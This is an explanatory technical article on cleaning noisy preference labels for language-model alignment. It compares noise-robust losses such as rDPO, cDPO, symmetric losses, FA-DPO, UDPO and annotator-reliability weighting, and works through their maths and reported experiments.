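# Cleaning noisy preference data without verified labels: reweighting, filtering and ensemble agreement

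## Noisy preference labels and the missing ground truth

Developers use preference data to teach a language model which answers people like better. Each record, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The labels come from paid annotators, users or other AI models, and many are wrong or inconsistent. Cleaning the data means finding the unreliable pairs and dealing with them. Almost no one has verified labels to check against, so a cleaning method has to rely on the existing labels or on an outside judgement that may also be wrong.

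Anthropic released a widely used dataset of this sort, which later papers call HH-RLHF. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. They could also indicate how strong their preference was. The team discarded comparisons at the weakest level and ignored the strength of the rest, so strong and mild preferences got the same binary label.

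### From labels to a training loss

Most training methods interpret these labels through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

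Two pairs from HH-RLHF show how much the clarity of a preference can vary. In one, the user asks for a singer's home address; the chosen response refuses and the rejected one supplies an address. In the other, the user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses only ask what kind of running or programme the user wants. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, scored both pairs with ten reward models trained on the dataset. The average gap between the chosen and rejected responses was 9.16 for the address and 0.0027 for the running routine. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps imply a near-certain preference for the refusal and almost even odds between the two running responses, but the dataset gives both pairs the same kind of binary label.

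A model that produces such scores is a reward model. Developers train it by minimising, over all pairs, the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. A negative margin means that the model disagrees with the label. In the older recipe, reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting too far from the model it started as.

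Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form. Rearranging it expresses the score through the language model's own probabilities: r equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the model in training and π_ref the starting model. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

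$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

With both losses, a wrong label affects the model more than a correct one when the model already ranks the pair correctly. For a pair ranked correctly with a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 if the label is correct. Reversing the label changes the margin to −2 and the loss to 2.13. The gradient is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the reversed one, so the wrong label's gradient is about seven times as large. Developers can't simply drop this weighting, because Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

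### Error, difficulty and honest disagreement

The simplest kind of error is the random flip, such as a slip of the mouse, which reverses the label the annotator would otherwise have recorded (the true preference). Every pair has the same probability ε, the flip rate, of being flipped. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a noise-tolerant training method, assumes random flips and notes that preference data avoid a complication of ordinary classification, where one class may have more errors than another. In preference data, the "class" is only whether the better response comes first or second, and anyone can swap the order, so the asymmetry disappears. Random flips are also easy to create deliberately. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for noisy and ambiguous pairs, swaps the chosen and rejected responses of each training pair independently, with a probability of up to 30%.

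Real labeling errors depend on both the annotator and the difficulty of the pair. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020), labelers' agreement with researchers on summary comparisons ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. This range therefore mixes annotator-specific error with pair difficulty.

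Label noise is called instance-dependent when the chance of error varies with the content of the pair. For example, Bai and colleagues, who had not expected Anthropic's crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, noticed that they often preferred responses with broken web links. Adding more crowdworkers will not average out this kind of error, because they probably won't check the links either.

Labelers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially between similar outputs, and that labelers who understood the task alike still disagreed. Its authors and their hired labelers made the same choice on only 38% of sentiment queries and 46% of summarisation queries, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. Agreement also depends on the question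 asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. Presumably some of them put more weight on safety than others did, and more careful labeling would not have removed that difference.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lower-scoring response sometimes wins by design, which makes disagreement harder to distinguish from error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) counts every such win as noise. It takes a large reward model as the truth and simulates three kinds of faulty annotator. The first flips labels at random. The "stochastic" annotator prefers the better response with probability σ(gap/γ), where a larger γ means more erratic choices. The "Gaussian" annotator adds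 a random error to each response's score and picks the higher total, much as an imperfect AI judge might.

At γ = 1 the stochastic annotator is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. Gao and colleagues list the values of γ that produced each noise rate, and γ = 1 falls between the values for 20% and 25% on the summarisation data and between those for 25% and 30% on Anthropic's helpfulness data. So if the large reward model's scores are on the right scale, annotators who behaved exactly as the standard training loss assumes would still produce between 20% and 30% "noisy" labels by this definition.

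*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, a theoretical paper from 2025, distinguishes "mislabeled" datasets, which contain flips, from "uncertain" ones, which contain draws from σ(gap/ω). The second is the same model as the stochastic annotator, with a different symbol. The distinction matters in practice. When Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs with a wide gap between the two scores, the noise rate fell for the stochastic and Gaussian annotators, whose errors cluster in close pairs, but did not change for random flips.

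### What the agreement figures measure

Two figures are often cited as evidence that preference labels are noisy. The lower one comes from Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues agreed with crowdworkers' judgements about 63% of the time, a rate they called poor. It is based on about 320 test samples, so sampling error alone is around five percentage points either way. They also suspected that the subsample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

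OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labelers who produced its training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the data and had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. This is a small reason not to treat agreement as a measure of skill.

Agreement rates vary more widely in later datasets. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) collected four annotations per pair and found 67.0% agreement on average, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven task categories. These rates are not really comparable, because some are for agreement between annotators and researchers and others for agreement among annotators, the pairs differ in difficulty, and the treatment of ties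 can change the result by almost twenty points.

Ties matter a good deal for the most quoted figure, that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. It comes from the abstract of Gao and colleagues' paper and is based on a ten-row table compiled from earlier work. Nine rows cover labels from AI judges or reward models. Only one covers human labels, and it gives 19 to 37% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions.

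That row goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which measured how often two people agreed but reported no noise rate. The two agreed 81% of the time when only votes for a winner counted, and 63% when ties counted too. Subtracting each from 100 gives 19 and 37. The 37 is hard to defend as an error rate because it includes every case in which one person called a tie and the other slightly preferred one answer. With ties as a third option, two people voting at random would agree only 33% of the time. The samples are also small, at 479 votes without ties and 721 with them. Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues used 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom they described as more skilled than crowd workers.

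The 15 to 34% in the row for AI judges on the same questions also comes from subtracting rates of agreement from 100%, in this case GPT-4's 85% and 66% agreement with humans. It measures how often GPT-4 and a person differ, not how often either is wrong.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* repeats the concern that the HH-RLHF dataset contains more than 25% noise, citing Wang and colleagues among others. Wang and colleagues were more cautious. They found that about 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin across their ten reward models, and wrote that such pairs "may have incorrect preference labels".

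### Why disagreement is not a flip rate

Suppose that every pair has one correct answer and that two annotators, working independently, are each right with probability a. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=a^2+(1-a)^2$$

For agreement of 63%, this gives a = 0.755, so each annotator is right about 75.5% of the time and the flip rate is about 24.5%. Subtracting agreement from 100% would overstate the flip rate at 37%. For OpenAI's 72.6% agreement, the accuracy is 83.6% and the flip rate is 16.4%. Even the 81% agreement from MT-Bench implies errors in about 11% of labels, compared with the 19% that subtraction would give.

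These conversions depend on assumptions that may well be false. If the Anthropic researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be right only 63% of the time and the flip rate would be 37%. If both groups were misled by the same fluent but false answers, they would agree on wrong labels, and the true flip rate could be higher than the estimate based on agreement. If a pair has no single correct answer, accuracy is undefined for that pair.

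In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and individual labelers agreed with researchers at the same rate. If everyone is equally accurate and makes errors independently, each person is right about 83% of the time. A majority of three labelers would then be right about 92% of the time and agree with a researcher about 78% of the time, close to the measured agreement rate of 77%.

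This result is consistent with each comparison having a single correct answer, but it is equally consistent with no comparison having one and each splitting people 83 to 17, because the arithmetic and the predicted 78% are the same. The result therefore can't distinguish labeling errors from differences in taste. It does count against a third possibility, in which some pairs are coin tosses and people are unanimous on all the others, because then a vote of three would have gained nothing.

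### The identification problem

The same ambiguity appears within a single pair. Let p be the share of people who would prefer response A if nobody made an error, and let each label flip with probability ε. The share of recorded labels in favour of A is then

$$q=p(1-\varepsilon)+(1-p)\varepsilon$$

Say that A gets 70% of the recorded labels. Very different situations produce that number.

| True preference for A | Flip rate ε | Recorded preference for A | Errors among the labels for B |
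|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 70% | none |
| 75% | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| 100% | 30% | 70% | all |

In the top row, the labels for B record a minority opinion, and changing or removing them erases it. In the bottom row, every label for B is wrong and should be reversed. The recorded labels look the same in both cases, and any flip rate from 0 to 30% fits them with some value of p. Training a reward model does not resolve the ambiguity, because with enough data the model learns the recorded 70% preference for A, which is a reward margin of about 0.85. The margin should be 1.10 if the true preference is 75%, and it has no upper limit if everybody prefers A.

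*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the problem in general form for classification. The probabilities of the recorded labels are the product of the true label probabilities and the rates at which annotators record each true label as another. Anyone who knows the error rates can calculate the true probabilities. If both are unknown, several combinations give the same product, and no amount of data can identify the right one without an added assumption.

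Most pairs in preference data carry only one label. A single vote for A or B doesn't show what share of annotators would prefer A, so a model has to infer that share from other pairs it treats as similar. Repeated labels would help. *InstanT* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, reproduces a proof that three independent noisy labels per example are enough to recover error rates that vary with the content, but two are not. Even this proof assumes that each example has a true label and that annotators err independently.

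### What a cleaning method has to assume

Every method therefore has to rely on something outside the preference data. The simplest option is to assume that the flip rate is known and correct the loss for it, as *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) does. Another is to trust a calibrated model, one whose predicted probability that a label is correct matches how often such labels are correct. This requires calibration against correct labels. Bai and colleagues found their helpfulness models very well calibrated, but they measured this against the crowdworkers' recorded choices, which included errors.

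A method can also use the small-loss criterion, which treats pairs that a model fits easily as probably labelled correctly. This assumes that models learn the true pattern more readily than the errors, which is plausible when the errors are random flips but much less so when they come from a habit that many annotators share. Another approach is to use independent judges, such as reward models trained on other data, on the assumption that they do not make the same mistakes as the annotators.

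Finally, a developer can obtain a trusted set, a small number of pairs with verified labels, and use it to guide how they treat the rest. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes two such sets, of 256 and 512 pairs, for a method it uses as a comparison. Three language models judged the pairs, and the researchers reversed a label when all three judged it wrong. The verification therefore depends on the assumption that the judges are independent.

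A method can handle the pairs it flags as suspect in three ways. Reweighting keeps them but reduces their influence on training. Filtering removes them. Label flipping keeps them but swaps the chosen and rejected responses. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) defines cleaning as removal or correction, and also applies it to poor prompts and responses, which label flipping cannot fix.

Whether to flip, remove or keep flagged pairs depends on how many of them are mislabeled. If 60% are, flipping them all corrects those labels but makes the other 40% wrong, so the group's error rate falls only from 60% to 40%. Removing the group eliminates its errors but also discards its correct labels. If fewer than half of the flagged labels are wrong, flipping them all introduces more errors than it fixes.

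## Correcting the training loss for an assumed flip rate: robust DPO

If developers knew the flip rate, they could leave every wrong label in the data and adjust the loss to compensate. Robust DPO, or rDPO, does this with a single assumed flip rate, ε, for the whole dataset. *Provably Robust DPO* introduced it in 2024, and most later methods, including those that filter pairs by training loss, are compared against it.

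Let m be the margin inside the DPO loss, and ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) the loss itself. Reversing a label changes m to −m.

### Adding or subtracting the reversed loss

Putting the model's own preference, σ(m), into the earlier formula for recorded labels gives the probability with which the recorded label should appear:

$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$$

The direct approach is to minimise −log p̃. Practitioners first adopted something simpler. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO, or cDPO, in a 2023 note. It mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

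$$\mathcal{L}_{cDPO}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

cDPO uses label smoothing, a standard classification technique in which the training target is 1 − ε instead of 1. Minimising the cDPO loss minimises an upper bound on the direct loss, −log p̃. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained reward models with the same formula.

rDPO subtracts the opposite loss and then divides:

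$$\mathcal{L}_{rDPO}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The two formulas differ only in a sign and a divisor, so they are easy to confuse, but they behave very differently. To see why, let m now be the margin measured in the direction of the true preference. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average rDPO loss is

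$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\ell(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(m)=\ell(m)$$

The ℓ(−m) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε. The rDPO loss on noisy labels, averaged over the random flips, therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels. This makes the rDPO loss an unbiased estimate of the clean DPO loss.

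The same calculation for cDPO gives [(1 − ε)² + ε²]ℓ(m) + 2ε(1 − ε)ℓ(−m). At ε = 0.2 the weights are 0.68 and 0.32, the same as plain DPO's average loss with 32% of labels flipped. Smoothing labels that already have 20% noise therefore moves the average loss further from the clean loss than plain DPO does, but it also limits how confident the model can become. For a single label, cDPO's loss is lowest at σ(m) = 0.8, a margin of 1.39, and above that it pushes the margin back down.

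### What each loss does to one pair

For a given pair, the three losses differ only in their gradient weight. A positive weight pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down, and a negative weight does the reverse. DPO's weight is σ(−m), which is always positive. cDPO's is σ(−m) − ε, and rDPO's is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, cDPO subtracts 0.2 from every DPO weight and rDPO adds 0.33.

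In this example, the model already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2 (after scaling by β), and the pair's label has a 20% chance of being reversed. The last column of the table below is 80% of the push from a correct label minus 20% of the push from a reversed one.

| Loss | Correct label, margin +2 | Reversed label, margin −2 | Average push towards the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
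| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | 0.12 |

On clean labels, DPO would push the margin up with a weight of 0.12, which rDPO matches exactly on average. Plain DPO on the noisy labels pushes the margin down, because the reversed labels, though rare, each have much more weight than a correct one.

But the largest number in the table is rDPO's 1.21, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. rDPO adds the same constant to every pair, whether or not its label is correct. It works because the somewhat increased weights of four correct labels add up to more than the much larger weight of one reversed label.

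That vote has to take place across different pairs, since most pairs carry only one label. The flips can average out only if the network generalises from pair to pair instead of memorising each one separately. rDPO does not discourage memorisation, because at ε = 0.2 its weight never falls below 0.33, however large the margin, and its loss on a single pair has no lower limit.

### The cost of the division, and of a wrong rate

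rDPO buys the correct average with extra variance. At a margin of 2 and ε = 0.2, a correct label gives a loss of −0.54 and a reversed one gives 2.79. These average to 0.13, the clean value, but any one label lands far from it. In general the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,m^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

The standard deviation is 1/(1 − 2ε) times that of plain DPO on the same labels, or 1.7 times at a flip rate of 20% and 5 times at 40%. *Provably Robust DPO* gives the variance before dividing by 1 − 2ε, so this factor does not appear, and correctly notes that both versions have the same best model. But leaving out the division shrinks the useful signal by the same factor as the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio does not improve.

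To match DPO trained on clean labels, rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs, according to the paper's bound. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. At 50%, the labels carry no information, so more data doesn't help.

All of this requires the right ε. If response A gets a share q of the recorded labels, the rDPO loss is lowest when the model's preference for A is

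$$\sigma(m)=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

which is the formula for recorded preferences solved backwards. Take the earlier example, in which A gets 70% of the labels. An assumed rate of 10% produces a learned preference of 75%, a rate of 20% produces 83%, and a rate of 30% produces certainty. The developer's guess therefore decides the answer. A guess that is too low leaves some of the noise in, while one that is too high turns real disagreement into false confidence. Above 30% in this example the formula gives more than 100%, which means that the loss has no minimum and training drives the margin up without limit.

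cDPO errs in the other direction. With the same 70% and ε = 0.2, it teaches the model a preference of 62%.

### The original guarantee and experiments

*Provably Robust DPO* proves that the expected reward of the trained model falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of pairs. The proof covers log-linear models, which amounts to training only the last layer of a language model on top of fixed features. It also requires a known ε and a starting model whose responses cover the feature space well. For a full neural network, the corresponding bound on the parameters contains a term that more data does not shrink. Setting ε to zero gave what the researchers believed was the first performance guarantee for DPO itself.

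Their main experiment matched these assumptions closely. GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in sentiment. They then randomly flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. After 1,000 steps, rDPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83.

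Training a separate reward model and then using reinforcement learning changed the ranking. The uncorrected version scored 0.78, label smoothing 0.87 and the rDPO correction 0.94. The same smoothing formula that hurt DPO helped the reward model.

A test on real noise used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with assumed flip rates from 10% to 40%. A rate of 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.20% over the starting model, compared with 45.78% for DPO and 39.16% for cDPO.

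The 10% flip rate comes from tuning, not from measuring the noise. Anthropic's 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers would imply a rate of about 24.5% if both groups made errors independently and equally often. Cross-validation can show which ε trains the better model, but a value can do well for reasons unrelated to flips. For example, a larger ε also makes every update larger.

### Symmetric losses: no rate at all

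Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, removed ε by changing the shape of the loss. A loss is symmetric if the penalties for a label and its opposite always add up to the same constant, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K. Under random flips the average loss is then

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon K$$

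Flipped labels shrink the loss and add a constant, but neither change affects which model minimizes it. This holds for any flip rate below 50%, so training doesn't require knowing the rate. DPO's logistic loss doesn't have this property because its penalty for a badly wrong label grows without limit.

SymPO keeps DPO's margin but replaces the logarithm with a symmetric loss such as the sigmoid, ℓ(z) = 1/(1 + eᶻ). The gradient weight becomes σ(m)σ(−m), which is 0.105 at a margin of +2 and also at −2. With DPO, the reversed label had about seven times the weight of the correct one.

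Instead of requiring a known flip rate, Nishimori and colleagues assume that flips do not depend on the content of the pair, which they acknowledge is a limitation. Their theory does allow different error rates depending on which response comes first. They motivate this with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model, whatever the quality. But that annotator has a 100% error rate on pairs where the older model wrote the better answer, and the theory requires rates below 50%.

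Symmetric losses also discard information about how strong a preference is. Whether A gets 55%, 70% or 95% of the labels, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the model gives A a 100% chance of being preferred. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, getting the order right is enough to improve on the starting model. That guarantee is fairly weak for a dataset full of contested pairs, since the model may improve on average while treating every narrow majority as unanimous.

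The first test of the losses used pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 40% of labels flipped, a reward model trained with the logistic loss picked the larger digit 58.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the sigmoid loss and 70.8% for the ramp loss, both of which are symmetric. Symmetry alone does not make a loss easy to train with, since the unhinged loss, 1 − z, is also symmetric but reached only 61.6%, and on unflipped data it was more than ten points worse than the others.

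They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, and separately on 20,000 from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI judge. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with reference responses. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for DPO. They also tested the loss from *ROPO*, which blends the logistic and sigmoid losses. Its win rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the pure sigmoid loss on HH-RLHF and 2.3 points lower on UltraFeedback.

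### FA-DPO: a flip rate for each pair

Instance-dependent noise breaks the assumptions of both rDPO and symmetric losses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, went back to the direct loss −log p̃ and gave every pair its own flip rate, εₓ. They call the method flipping-aware DPO, or FA-DPO. With p = σ(m), its gradient weight is

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x}\,(1-p)$$

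For a pair on which the model is undecided (p = 0.5), the weight is 0.5 if the estimated flip rate is zero. An estimate of 20% reduces the weight to 0.3. At 50% the weight is zero, which filters out the pair. At 80% it is −0.3, which flips the label, so the model learns the opposite of the recorded preference.

The estimate comes from a small logistic regression. Its inputs are the average and the absolute difference of three quantities for the two responses: length, log-probability under the language model, and DPO's implied reward. These inputs don't depend on the order of the responses. Training first warms up the flip model, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model. The warm-up works because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. On one dataset with 20% flips, it raised accuracy from 84.96% to 98.56%.

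So FA-DPO assumes that the probability of a flip is a simple function of these features, instead of assuming a known rate. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss leads to the model that clean data would produce, provided the flip estimates are right, and that the flip model converges quickly if the language model already predicts the true preferences. Each theorem assumes the other's conclusion, so neither shows that the method can learn both the flip probabilities and the true preferences from noisy labels alone, which is the identification problem again.

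The two parts worked together in the experiments, but the flips suited the method. The researchers generated them with a logistic model on the same kind of features, flipping the pairs whose score passed a threshold of 0.8. They restricted FA-DPO to the length features to make its task harder, but errors that follow a threshold on a few simple features are still much easier to learn than the mistakes of a tired annotator.

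With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped this way, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.77% of clean test pairs correctly. The next best method reached 54.07%. DPO reached 51.87%, and rDPO reached 47.67%, which is worse than guessing. Theory predicts this failure because rDPO's correction depends on correct labels outnumbering reversed ones among similar pairs. If the flips concentrate on long responses, for example, most labels for those pairs may be wrong, and training harder on all of them makes the model less accurate.

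FA-DPO's advantage nearly disappears without added flips. On UltraFeedback, its accuracy was 2.30 points above the next best method, but its win rate was 0.15 points below DPO's. On HH_Golden, a variant of Anthropic's data with a much clearer gap between chosen and rejected responses, its gains in accuracy and win rate were both under half a point. These runs used the full set of features on the datasets' own noise, so they are a better test of practical value than the runs with added flips.

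### UDPO: an upper bound instead of a rate

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, returned to a single number for all pairs but relaxed what it has to mean. Their loss, unbiased DPO or UDPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{UDPO}=-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1},\qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Some algebra shows that this is −log p̃ up to a constant, so it is FA-DPO with the same flip rate for every pair. *Provably Robust DPO* had written down this loss two years earlier and set it aside because its average over the flips does not equal the clean DPO loss. With the right ε, however, −log p̃ is still lowest when the predicted share of recorded labels matches the real one, which happens exactly when the model has learned the true preference. The two losses therefore lead to the same answer with unlimited data, but they treat individual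 pairs very differently during training.

The UDPO weight is the estimated probability that the label is correct minus σ(m). A method called RE-PO uses that probability directly as a weight. At ε = 0.2, the UDPO weight is 0.09 for a margin of +2 and 0.23 for −2, compared with rDPO's 0.45 and 1.21. At a margin of −5, it falls to 0.02, while rDPO's rises to 1.33. UDPO thus nearly ignores labels that contradict a confident model. This protects the model from flipped labels, but if the model is confidently wrong and the label is right, the model learns almost nothing from it.

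The researchers' main practical claim is that *a* need not match the true flip rate, as long as it is high enough. They prove that UDPO still finds the best model when the data are cleaner than assumed, and extend this result to instance-dependent noise if *a* is high enough for the noisiest pair. For most uses, they recommend *a* = 0.8, which corresponds to a flip rate of 44%.

However, the proof assumes that every true preference is certain. Pushing a margin to infinity is then always right, so overestimating the noise does no harm, but it does if people really disagree. With a = 0.8, the loss favours complete certainty for any response that gets more than 55.6% of the recorded labels. In the 70% example, this is correct if everybody prefers A and annotators make errors 30% of the time, but wrong if 30% of people simply prefer B. Using the upper bound therefore replaces an assumption about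 the noise with the assumption that true preferences are certain.

A high value of a also makes the gradients very small. At a = 0.8 the weight never exceeds 0.056, so the researchers added a rescaled version, α-UDPO, that multiplies the loss by about 18.

They compared the methods on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit summaries. GPT-5 judged each method's answers against the starting model's. Averaged over both datasets and injected flip rates of 0%, 20% and 40%, UDPO won 85.9% of comparisons with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, rDPO 84.7% and DPO 71.4%. With a smaller Qwen model, the win rates were 79.4%, 74.5% and 65.9%, respectively. Each win rate is based on 1,000 test prompts, so sampling error alone is around plus or minus two points, and the Llama result is only weak evidence of a difference between UDPO and rDPO.

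The gap was clearer under instance-dependent noise, where the researchers made pairs with similar reward scores more likely to flip. At an average flip rate of 40%, UDPO had a win rate of 68.0% with the Qwen model, against 63.7% for rDPO and 56.4% for DPO. Concentrating flips in close pairs, as the simulations by Gao and colleagues also did, seems to imitate human error better than a threshold on length.

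### How much does rDPO help?

The later papers disagree sharply about their shared baseline. The table gives percentage win rates with 40% of labels flipped. These are comparable within each row but not across rows, because the models, judges and opponents differ.

| Test | DPO | rDPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 79.6 | 79.7 | 82.1 (sigmoid loss) |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 55.5 | 55.2 | 60.7 (sigmoid loss) |
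| Xu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 55.9 | 68.5 (FA-DPO) |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-3B | 69.8 | 84.4 | 85.6 (UDPO) |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, TL;DR, Llama-3.2-3B | 56.1 | 77.3 | 77.2 (UDPO) |

The result from Xu and colleagues is unsurprising, since their flips depended on content. The result from Nishimori and colleagues is harder to explain. They flipped labels at random and set rDPO's assumed flip rate to the true one, which is the situation rDPO was designed for, yet it made no difference. The flips may have done little damage for rDPO to correct. They trained for one pass over the data, and DPO lost only about five points on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. Wang, Liu and colleagues trained for three passes, and DPO lost almost sixteen points with the same share flipped.

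That does not fully account for the large gains in the last two rows. On TL;DR with no added flips, rDPO already beat DPO by 85.9% to 72.2%. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss and no flip-rate term, scored 86.5%. TL;DR has label noise of its own, but because IPO gained just as much without correcting for flips, DPO was probably a weak baseline in this setup for some other reason. Part of rDPO's apparent gain from noise correction may come from using a different loss.

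## Weighting each label by the estimated probability that it is correct: RE-PO

With rDPO and UDPO, the developer must specify the noise level before training. RE-PO estimates it during training and can do so separately for each annotator. The idea is much older than language models and comes from work on medical records.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

People who record the same facts about a patient sometimes disagree, and often nobody knows who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to estimate each observer's error rates in such cases.

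Neither the true answers nor the observers' error rates are known, but each could be used to estimate the other. Dawid and Skene start from a rough guess and alternate between the two estimates, a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM). The E-step (for expectation) calculates the probability of each possible answer, given the current error rates. The M-step (for maximization) re-estimates the error rates, weighting each possible answer by its probability. A round of EM never makes the recorded data less probable under the model.

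Suppose that an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers response A, and two annotators who are right 60% of the time prefer B. A majority vote picks B. But the first annotator's choice multiplies the odds for A by 9 (0.9/0.1), and each of the other two divides them by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). The odds for A are then 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, applied this idea to preferences. Their model, Crowd-BT, gives each object i a Bradley-Terry score sᵢ and each annotator k a reliability η_k, the probability that the annotator agrees with the true preference:

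$$P(i \succ_k j)=\eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j)+(1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i)$$

This is the earlier formula for recorded labels, with a separate flip rate of 1 − η_k for each annotator. An annotator who clicks at random has a reliability of 0.5, which makes both labels equally probable whatever the scores, so those labels don't affect the ranking. If an annotator misread the instructions and nearly always picks the wrong object, their reliability is near 0, and the model treats each of their labels as evidence for the opposite preference.

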